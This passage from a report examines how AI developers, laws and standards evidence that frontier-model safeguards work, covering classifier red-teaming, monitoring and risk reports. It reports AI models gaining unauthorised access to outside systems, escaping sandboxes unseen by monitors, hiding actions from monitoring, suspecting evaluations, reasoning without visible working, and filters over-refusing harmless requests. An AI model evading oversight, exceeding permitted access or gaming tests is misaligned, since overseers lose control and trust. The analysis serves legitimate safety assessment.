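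When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third parties were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. The report does not need a separate entry for how well each safeguard performed or how much risk remains. A developer could include the filter's failure rate in its summary of results, but it could also write only that it had assessed the risk and put suitable safeguards in place.

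Two other provisions make the record more reliable. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. They may redact sensitive material from what they publish, but must explain the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. If the filter later failed, the state could compare what the developer knew with what it published.

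The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It must also summarise its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally, and send these confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

New York's RAISE Act will impose very similar duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Earlier drafts also required third-party audits, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations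 (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final Act does not, so in both states the developer can still be the only party that assesses whether its filter works.

One document can probably satisfy both European and US state requirements. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a group that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53. A developer that tests its safeguards to the European standard will have most of the evidence it needs for an American report, though it doesn't have to publish all of that evidence in the US.

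### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the three state laws are very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to do so.

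The auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. Their reports must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complied with the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on how long developers keep the audit results and what they publish among the law's main provisions.

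Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audits as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes operate as intended. That is a real change, but a company can follow its process as intended and still have an ineffective safeguard. If a developer's framework commits it to testing the filter before every release, an auditor could confirm that the test took place, that the right people saw the result and that they approved the release under the company's own criteria. The developer would have complied even if those criteria allowed the filter to fail one time in five.

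How much further auditors go will probably depend on how they interpret the duty to assess internal controls. Auditors who treat the filter as an internal control may want to test it themselves, while those who take the term to mean the company's procedures for complying with the law may not test the filter at all.

Developers must also send Illinois's emergency management agency regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Federal rules could eventually replace some of these duties. The agency must list any federal laws, regulations or guidance that impose equivalent or stricter requirements on incident reports, risk mitigation or audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

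### The White House Accord

The most prominent federal commitment is unlikely to qualify, because it imposes nothing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop its models from hacking into systems.
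2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

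The second and third layers both depend on whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This standard covers how a control operates, not how well it is designed. A filter built to read only English could operate exactly as intended and still miss every request in French, and an auditor who kept strictly to the Accord's wording would have no reason to object.

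The Accord doesn't define "operating as intended" either. It contains no technical standards for what auditors must test, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but as of early December 2026, neither they nor the White House appears to have published a standard for "operating as intended".

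Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, and mentions that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for some of the steps, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

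| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place internal controls that monitor the models' alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

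A company has to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so it may choose the auditor before either knows what the auditor will measure the controls against. The board committees could also meet before the standards have been in use long enough for anyone to test whether the controls meet them.

The Accord does not mention residual risk or a testing interval, and the companies did not commit to publishing the auditors' findings. If an auditor found that the filter failed often, the board committee should hear about it, but users and the public might not.

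### General standards for managing AI risk

Three general standards also cover AI risk. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 followed that February and December. All three predate today's frontier models and most developers' safety frameworks. They are meant for any organisation that makes or uses AI, including a bank scoring loan applications, so they don't specify which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards.

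ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. It largely keeps ISO 31000's approach to controls, so it also sets no scale, test or interval for assessing whether they work.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements against which an organisation can seek certification. Its rules on listing controls, internal audits and residual risk are much like those of ISO/IEC 27001, and a customer would learn just as little about any one safeguard from a certificate. The organisation must also verify that its plan for treating risks is effective, but it decides what counts as effective.

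The voluntary NIST framework is more explicit about the evidence. Organisations should regularly assess how effective their existing controls are, involving either independent assessors or internal experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers. They should also document "negative residual risks", which NIST defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks. This definition is odd for a safeguard that works most of the time, because a developer might decide that its filter had mitigated the risk of biological weapons and leave that risk out of the sum, although some requests still got through. In July 2024, NIST added a voluntary profile for generative AI, which covers dangers such as help with chemical and biological weapons.

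These standards may still have some influence through the state laws. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so a developer that adopted the NIST recommendations in its framework would have to follow them.

### The AI rules side by side

| Rule | Risk paired with safeguard | Evidence of effectiveness | Frequency | Residual risk | Independent check | Public or confidential |
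|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, through risk tiers and Model Reports | Must test safeguards, including under attack, and report the results | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Must estimate it and compare it with the risk from the fully elicited model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
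| California SB 53 | Framework describes how safeguards address catastrophic risks | Must describe how it reviews safeguards; no set test | Report with each new model; yearly framework review | No separate entry | Must describe its use of third parties; no audit | Framework and reports public, with redactions; internal-use summaries confidential |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, from 2027 | No separate entry | No audit | Framework and reports public |
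| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Auditor assesses compliance and internal controls | Yearly audit from 2028 | No separate entry | Independent auditor | Framework and reports public; rules on publishing audit results; internal-use summaries go to the state |
| White House Accord | Names areas of risk but no particular safeguards | Internal team and auditor assess whether controls operate as intended | Not specified | Not mentioned | External auditor or evaluator | Reports go to a board committee; no commitment to publish |
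| ISO/IEC 23894 | Analysis should consider existing controls | No set test | No interval | Should document it | Not required | Organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control list follows from risk treatment | Must verify that the treatment plan is effective | Organisation sets the intervals | Management must accept it | Internal audit; outside certification is optional | Organisation decides |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Should document controls for each part of the system | Should assess the effectiveness of controls | "Regularly" | Should document it | Independent assessors or internal experts from outside the front-line team | Organisation decides |

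## What evidence do frontier AI developers publish that their safeguards work?

Frontier AI developers publish a lot about what their models can do and much less about how often their safeguards fail. In their safety frameworks, they state which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran on it. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

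A developer can conclude that a risk is low because its safeguards would prevent the harm, or because the model isn't capable of causing it. The published evidence is often stronger for the second reason, but evidence that a model lacks a capability doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

### Frameworks that start with capabilities

A risk register usually starts with an event and lists the controls against it. A safety framework starts with a capability, such as giving useful help to somebody who is making a biological weapon, and calls for particular safeguards once a model has it. The OpenAI entries below describe the company's April 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind entries describe the September 2025 one:

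| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a risk is paired with safeguards | Capability thresholds, with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and those it wants from the whole industry | "High" capability calls for safeguards before release; "Critical" calls for them during development too | "Critical capability levels", each with a planned response |
| Evidence | Risk reports covering threats, safeguards and past decisions | Separate internal reports on capabilities and safeguards; system cards for the public | A safety case, which is a reasoned argument backed by evidence |
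| Who decides that it suffices | Senior executives, with roles for the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| How residual risk is worded | "Very low" or "low" | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Whether the risk is at an acceptable level |
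| When the judgement is revisited | Every three to six months | With major releases or new evidence | Before launches that reach a level, and when the evidence changes |

In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after the model crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The pause is evidence that the framework can affect what the company does, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards worked once development resumed.

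If a model stays below a capability threshold, its developer has less need to show that the safeguards for that threshold work. For example, Google DeepMind concluded in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had reached none of the critical capability levels. Most of the evidence in such a report is therefore about what the model cannot do.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy considerably with version 3.0 in early 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic also gave up its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

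Meta's February 2025 framework says the company will not release a model rated "high" risk until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate". xAI's August 2025 policy is unusual in setting a number. It says a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. By the formula for clean samples, a tester would need 45 blocked requests in a row to show this with 90% confidence. But if each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

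In most of these cases, the people who decide whether the evidence is enough work for the company that wants to release the model. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He criticised the culture behind the reports, which doesn't show that any particular result was wrong.

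### Harmful requests blocked and harmless ones refused

The simplest evidence for a filter is the share of harmful requests it blocks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in early 2025, reports one of the most detailed public tests. Anthropic used software to generate 10,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Of these, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also increased refusals of ordinary user requests by 0.38 percentage points.

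With a sample of 10,000, the 4.4% is a precise estimate, but only for prompts like those tested. A determined person might think of a kind of prompt that the software did not generate.

The share of harmless requests that a filter refuses matters because a filter that blocked everything would stop every harmful request. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest. It would stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so around 98% of the requests it refused would be harmless. If the developer made the filter stricter to catch the last five harmful requests, it would probably refuse many more harmless ones.

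Anthropic has accepted more false refusals in biology in order to miss fewer cases of misuse. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei explains that keeping missed cases very low still causes significant numbers of false refusals, even after months of work on the filters. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also reports that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. These blocked attempts are better evidence that the filters work than the company's willingness to lose customers, but they don't show how many attempts the filters missed.

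Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic, in a November 2026 post on designing safety tests, recommends measuring harmful answers and false refusals together. A model that declined every question about suicide could score well on a test that counted refusals, yet fail to direct anyone to help. The company also advises testing longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A blocking rate from single questions wouldn't include those failures.

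### Hours of expert attack

Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a safeguard, deals with some of these problems. The testers often look for a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works on almost any question. Such a method is more worrying than a safeguard's failure on one oddly worded question.

Before publishing *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of the filters and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 the company put a revised version online, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

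The two results are compatible because the filters and the attackers were different. But if Anthropic had stopped after the first exercise, readers might have taken "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" as a lasting property of its filters. The second exercise was also a bug bounty, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 to the winners. Bounties attract people with many different ideas, but someone who expects to earn more by selling or using a method has little reason to report it.

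Anthropic described a newer version in January 2026. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and the filters refused only 0.05% of harmless requests. An attacker who finds a working method can reuse it, so the next attempt may be much more likely to succeed than a failure rate of one in 198,000 would imply.

Outside testers have reported some of the same progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested more than 30 leading AI systems over two years for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

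Increasing the time needed to break a safeguard from minutes to hours may discourage casual misuse and give the developer longer to notice an attack. But several hours is less than a working day for an expert, and the measured time depends on which experts do the testing. A register could record such a safeguard as "delays a skilled attacker by several hours", which is more useful than "effective".

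### How much the monitors see

Filters mainly deal with people who misuse a model. Developers also need to notice when a model working as an agent, with access to files and software, does something nobody wanted. A common safeguard is a monitor, often another AI model, that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and can stop the agent or alert a person.

A monitor's effectiveness depends on the share of activity it covers and the share of bad actions it catches within that activity. Public evidence on both is limited. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many monitoring techniques are new and that how well they work, and where their limits lie, is poorly understood.

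Coverage can have gaps that a company doesn't know about. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company looked for further cases:

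| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 from tests where Claude might have had internet access | Found three incidents, but missed a set of relevant transcripts |
| August | The missed set, which staff noticed while gathering material for METR | Found a fourth incident, from January |
| Wider search | About 481 million, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude | Found the same four and no others as serious |

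The wider search is impressive in scale, and it found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check. But a scan that finds all four known cases could still miss more than 40% of similar ones, by the 90% bound used for clean samples. The staff who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the miss, since many of the organisations described earlier would have needed an auditor to find it.

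The company's August 2026 risk report also covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A monitor's track record provides no evidence about agents like these, because it covers only the activity the monitor watches.

OpenAI let two researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report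 given to OpenAI.

AISI has since measured how well a monitor works against newer models. It told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach, while the monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a recent model whose developer AISI did not name.

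The 45% covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is a better measure of the monitor, because the 16% also includes the effect of the model's refusals, which might be less frequent in other circumstances. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so the result is not an estimate of how often the released model escapes from real systems.

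### An argument in eight claims

No single test covers every way a model could cause a disaster, so some developers combine their evidence in a structured safety argument. An early public example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

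Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages. Its first part is about misalignment, which means that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The concern is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The argument divides misalignment into three kinds and judges each in two steps:

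| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would Anthropic stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Has happened, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Only the last column is about safeguards. The middle column depends on how models behave, how Anthropic trained them and what they can do. This layout helps readers see that the safeguards are weakest in the second row, where the argument relies most on the problem being unlikely to exist.

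Much of the table depends on another claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The absence of serious misbehaviour in the records is good evidence that none has occurred only if models can't hide it well. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

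The case for the safeguards has four steps: a misaligned model would probably have to attempt harm many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then prevent a catastrophe. Even a monitor that catches only 30% of attempts could have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts.

However, this assumes that the monitor's chance of catching one attempt doesn't depend on whether it missed the others. If the monitor misses one attempt because it can't recognise that type of behaviour, it may miss all ten. The argument also doesn't cover a disaster that takes only one attempt, so the report treats irreversible harm separately.

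In February 2026 Anthropic rated this risk "very low". The August report raised the rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It is encouraging that Anthropic revised a rating after a control failed, which many organisations do slowly or not at all. But a reader who saw only the word "low" might not realise that the company thought the risk had gone up.

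### METR's review of the argument

On 20 October 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they describe as "relatively lightweight". They read the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public version, but had no other evidence from the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

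Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

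The last point is the most serious. An assessment is useful only if it would probably have given a different result for a more dangerous model. If Anthropic's method would also have rated a riskier model "low", the rating provides no evidence that the risk is low, although it could still be correct.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of a monitor's mistakes could help somebody evade it. But even a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

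A made-up calculation shows why a low residual risk is not evidence of an effective control. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic, and the attempt succeeds only if the model is capable enough and the safeguards fail:

| | Model is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model, weak safeguards | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Capable model, strong safeguards | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
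| Capable model, weak safeguards | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The first two rows have the same residual risk, so a register with only a residual score would not show the difference between them. If the developer in the first row releases a more capable model with the same safeguards, it moves to the third row and the risk becomes 500 times higher. The developer in the second row already has safeguards that control the risk from a capable model. If METR is right, Anthropic's position in July was closer to the first row than the second, although nobody has quantified it.

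Welcome Health could make the same mistake with an empty concrete storage building. The fire risk there would be low even if every alarm had a flat battery. If the hospital took the low risk score as proof that the alarms worked and moved patients in, it would discover too late that they didn't.

In May, METR had come to a similar conclusion about another part of Anthropic's argument, the February report's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the claim but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". One problem was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mostly by later evidence that the model wasn't capable of such research in key fields.

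Confidence that rests on a model's limited capabilities can fade quickly. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to have been low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had reported that they had not, but said it was less confident than before.

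### Anthropic's position

Anthropic maintains that the risk was low but doesn't claim to have ruled out misalignment. The August report lists its limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and some forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In its November post on safety tests, the company similarly concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an "eval" is a test of a model). Anthropic and METR therefore disagree mainly about how much confidence the evidence supports despite its gaps.

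Anthropic also argues that outside reviewers need more access. The October review took place under older terms, before the company announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data and interviews with staff for a separate November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

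Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepts that these redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but it is less convincing for a safeguard's failure rate, which a company could often publish without explaining how to cause the failures.

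Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic has made costly choices for safety. For example, it had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber-attacks. The delay probably cost the company sales and is good evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the new safeguards work.

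### Results that expire with each new model

A developer that tests its safeguards thoroughly still has to decide how long the results remain valid. An owner can test a smoke alarm on a schedule because it wears out gradually, but the evidence for an AI safeguard can lapse the day the developer moves to a new model.

An AISI test reported in December 2026 shows how abrupt the change can be. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run to take control of the network. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

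AISI was testing capability, so it had switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated company had no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't prove that these models could break into any well-defended organisation. But an argument that the risk was low because models couldn't carry out such an attack would have been well supported for GPT-5.6 Sol and wrong for its successors.

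A new model can also undermine tests of the safeguards themselves. If a filter lets through 1% of harmful requests, a more capable model may give much more dangerous answers to them. The new model may behave in ways that an old monitor misses, as in AISI's sandbox test, where recent models avoided detection far more often than earlier ones.

Anthropic's August report covers models as of 15 July, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5, which the company released later. The evidence was three months old when METR's review came out in October. A report every three to six months is frequent compared with most risk registers, but a rating can still be out of date for much of that time if new models arrive between reports. It would make more sense to run the main safeguard tests on each new model than on a fixed schedule, and to add tests between releases when new methods of attack are discovered.

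The problem also affects organisations that don't develop AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. If Welcome Health last rated its cyber-security controls in 2025, the controls may not have changed since, but its attackers now have better tools.

### Models that suspect a test

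A manager may check invoices more carefully than usual when an auditor is watching. Tests of AI models can have the same problem, because some models detect signs of testing. If a model behaves better when it detects them, a good test result may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI ran an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended when it has an opportunity not to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

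A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that the model was only pretending to behave well in the 96%, or that it misbehaves in the other 4%. We would also need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work, because if it does so just as often there, the suspicion might make little difference. But AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether somebody is monitoring them, as 凤凰网 reports, so developers can't assume that recognising a test is harmless.

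Developers could lose much of the evidence from their tests if models suspect they are being tested. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If all 200 count, the 90% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only eight would be free of suspicion, and the upper bound based on those eight would be 25%. The developer might be unable to rely on even those eight, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

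A model's recognising a test weakens good results more than bad ones, because misbehaviour is still worrying when the model suspects it is being tested. It also matters less for a separate filter that scores each request by fixed rules, since the filter would score a test and a real request the same way. Recognition most weakens results about the model's own conduct, which are central to Anthropic's claim that unknown misalignment is unlikely.

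Anthropic says it has stress-tested its alignment assessment against this problem, but acknowledges in its list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In March, METR (2026) argued that test recognition might weaken the results of the alignment assessment in an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. This was METR's main disagreement with that report.

Developers can make tests more realistic, or compare a model's behaviour in runs where it does and doesn't mention a test. They can also rely more on records of real work, where there is no test to recognise, but then they need monitors that can tell what the model is doing. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model it had tested. The more work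 a model can do without writing it down, the less evidence is available to a monitor that reads its reasoning. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

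## How do AI developers' records compare with those of other fields?

Frontier AI developers publish more test results for their safeguards than most organisations do for their controls. They publish much less about who is responsible for each safeguard, how much risk they would accept and which known faults they have yet to fix. Organisations in fields that record those things more fully tend to keep their test results private.

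### Nine items in four fields

The table below compares typical practice. The government column is based on the ANAO's register and framework, the financial column covers listed companies in the United States, and the process safety column covers plants that calculate how often their controls would fail. The entries for AI developers cover only publicly available information. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI developers' safety arguments with those of older safety-critical industries. It describes the hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions against them, and the duty holder, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

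| Item | Government register | Financial reporting controls | Process safety | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk paired with control | Yes, in the internal register | Yes, often in a risk and control matrix | Yes, for each cause of an accident | Partly, through capability levels |
| Named owner | Control owner | Management is accountable; owner per control is optional | Duty holder for the remaining risk | Executives and committees, but rarely an owner per safeguard |
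| Rating or measure | No effectiveness field | Grades for deficiencies | Probability of failure on demand | Blocking rates or hours of attack for some safeguards |
| Evidence | Outside the register | Inspected records and repeated checks | Proof tests and pooled failure data | System cards, papers and risk reports |
| Test dates and frequency | Reporting schedule, but no test interval for each control | Yearly assessment | Test interval is part of the calculation | Mostly with new models; some reports every three to six months |
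| Residual risk against tolerance | Risk rating beside tolerance | No score; asks whether a material error is reasonably possible | Accident frequency against a numerical target | Words such as "low", without a stated probability |
| Tracking of defects | Mitigation plan and its owner, where necessary | Written reports to management and the audit committee | Hazard log | Some incident reports, but no full public list of open faults |
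| Independent assurance | Internal audit of key controls | Outside auditor at larger companies | Regulator can review the calculations | Some outside evaluation; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Publication | Risks, ratings and tolerances, but not controls | Conclusions and material weaknesses, but not most tests | Little, unless there is an accident | Many test results, some with redactions |

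The process safety column describes the method, which plants don't always follow. Buncefield's defects log did not show how often the gauge stuck.

AI developers compare best with other fields in what they publish. A British company can comply with Provision 29 in about two pages that describe no tests. Anthropic, by contrast, has published the share of attacks that got through its filters and reported that one person found a universal jailbreak. AI developers may publish such results partly because few outsiders could otherwise check their controls. A plant's regulator or a company's auditor can examine the evidence in private, but until recently hardly anyone had a legal right to see an AI developer's tests.

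### Not done or not published?

A gap in the last column can mean that a company has not done something or that it has not disclosed it. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it did not publish a system card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. xAI had not published the results at that point, but it may have run the tests.

Sometimes a company's own disclosure shows a gap in practice. The Future of Life Institute, which advocates reducing large-scale risks from AI, compares AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. According to the 2026 index, OpenAI has disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" by staff.

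Most gaps in what developers publish remain ambiguous. For example, the Future of Life Institute does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. What companies keep private can be worse than what they publish. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after they saw the examples it had withheld.

### A register row for Anthropic's filters

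The public results for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are unusually detailed, so the classifiers are a fair test of how much of a register row an outsider could fill in. "Blank" below means the entry is missing from the published results described in the previous section.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Somebody uses a Claude model to help make a biological weapon |
| Cause | The person gets round the model's own safety training |
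| Control | Filters that block harmful requests and answers |
| Control owner | Blank |
| Measured effect | 4.4% of 10,000 generated attack prompts succeeded with the filters, and 86% without them (early 2025) |
| Side effect | Refusal of 0.05% of harmless requests (January 2026 version) |
| Required performance | Blank |
| Effectiveness rating | Blank |
| Latest result | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts (January 2026 version) |
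| Next test | Blank for the filters; general risk reports every three to six months |
| Known faults | The serious vulnerability; blank on whether Anthropic has fixed it |
| Residual risk | Words such as "low" for broad risks; blank for what remains after these filters |
| Risk tolerance | Blank |
| Independent assurance | Outsiders attacked the filters for rewards; blank for an independent judgement of the results |

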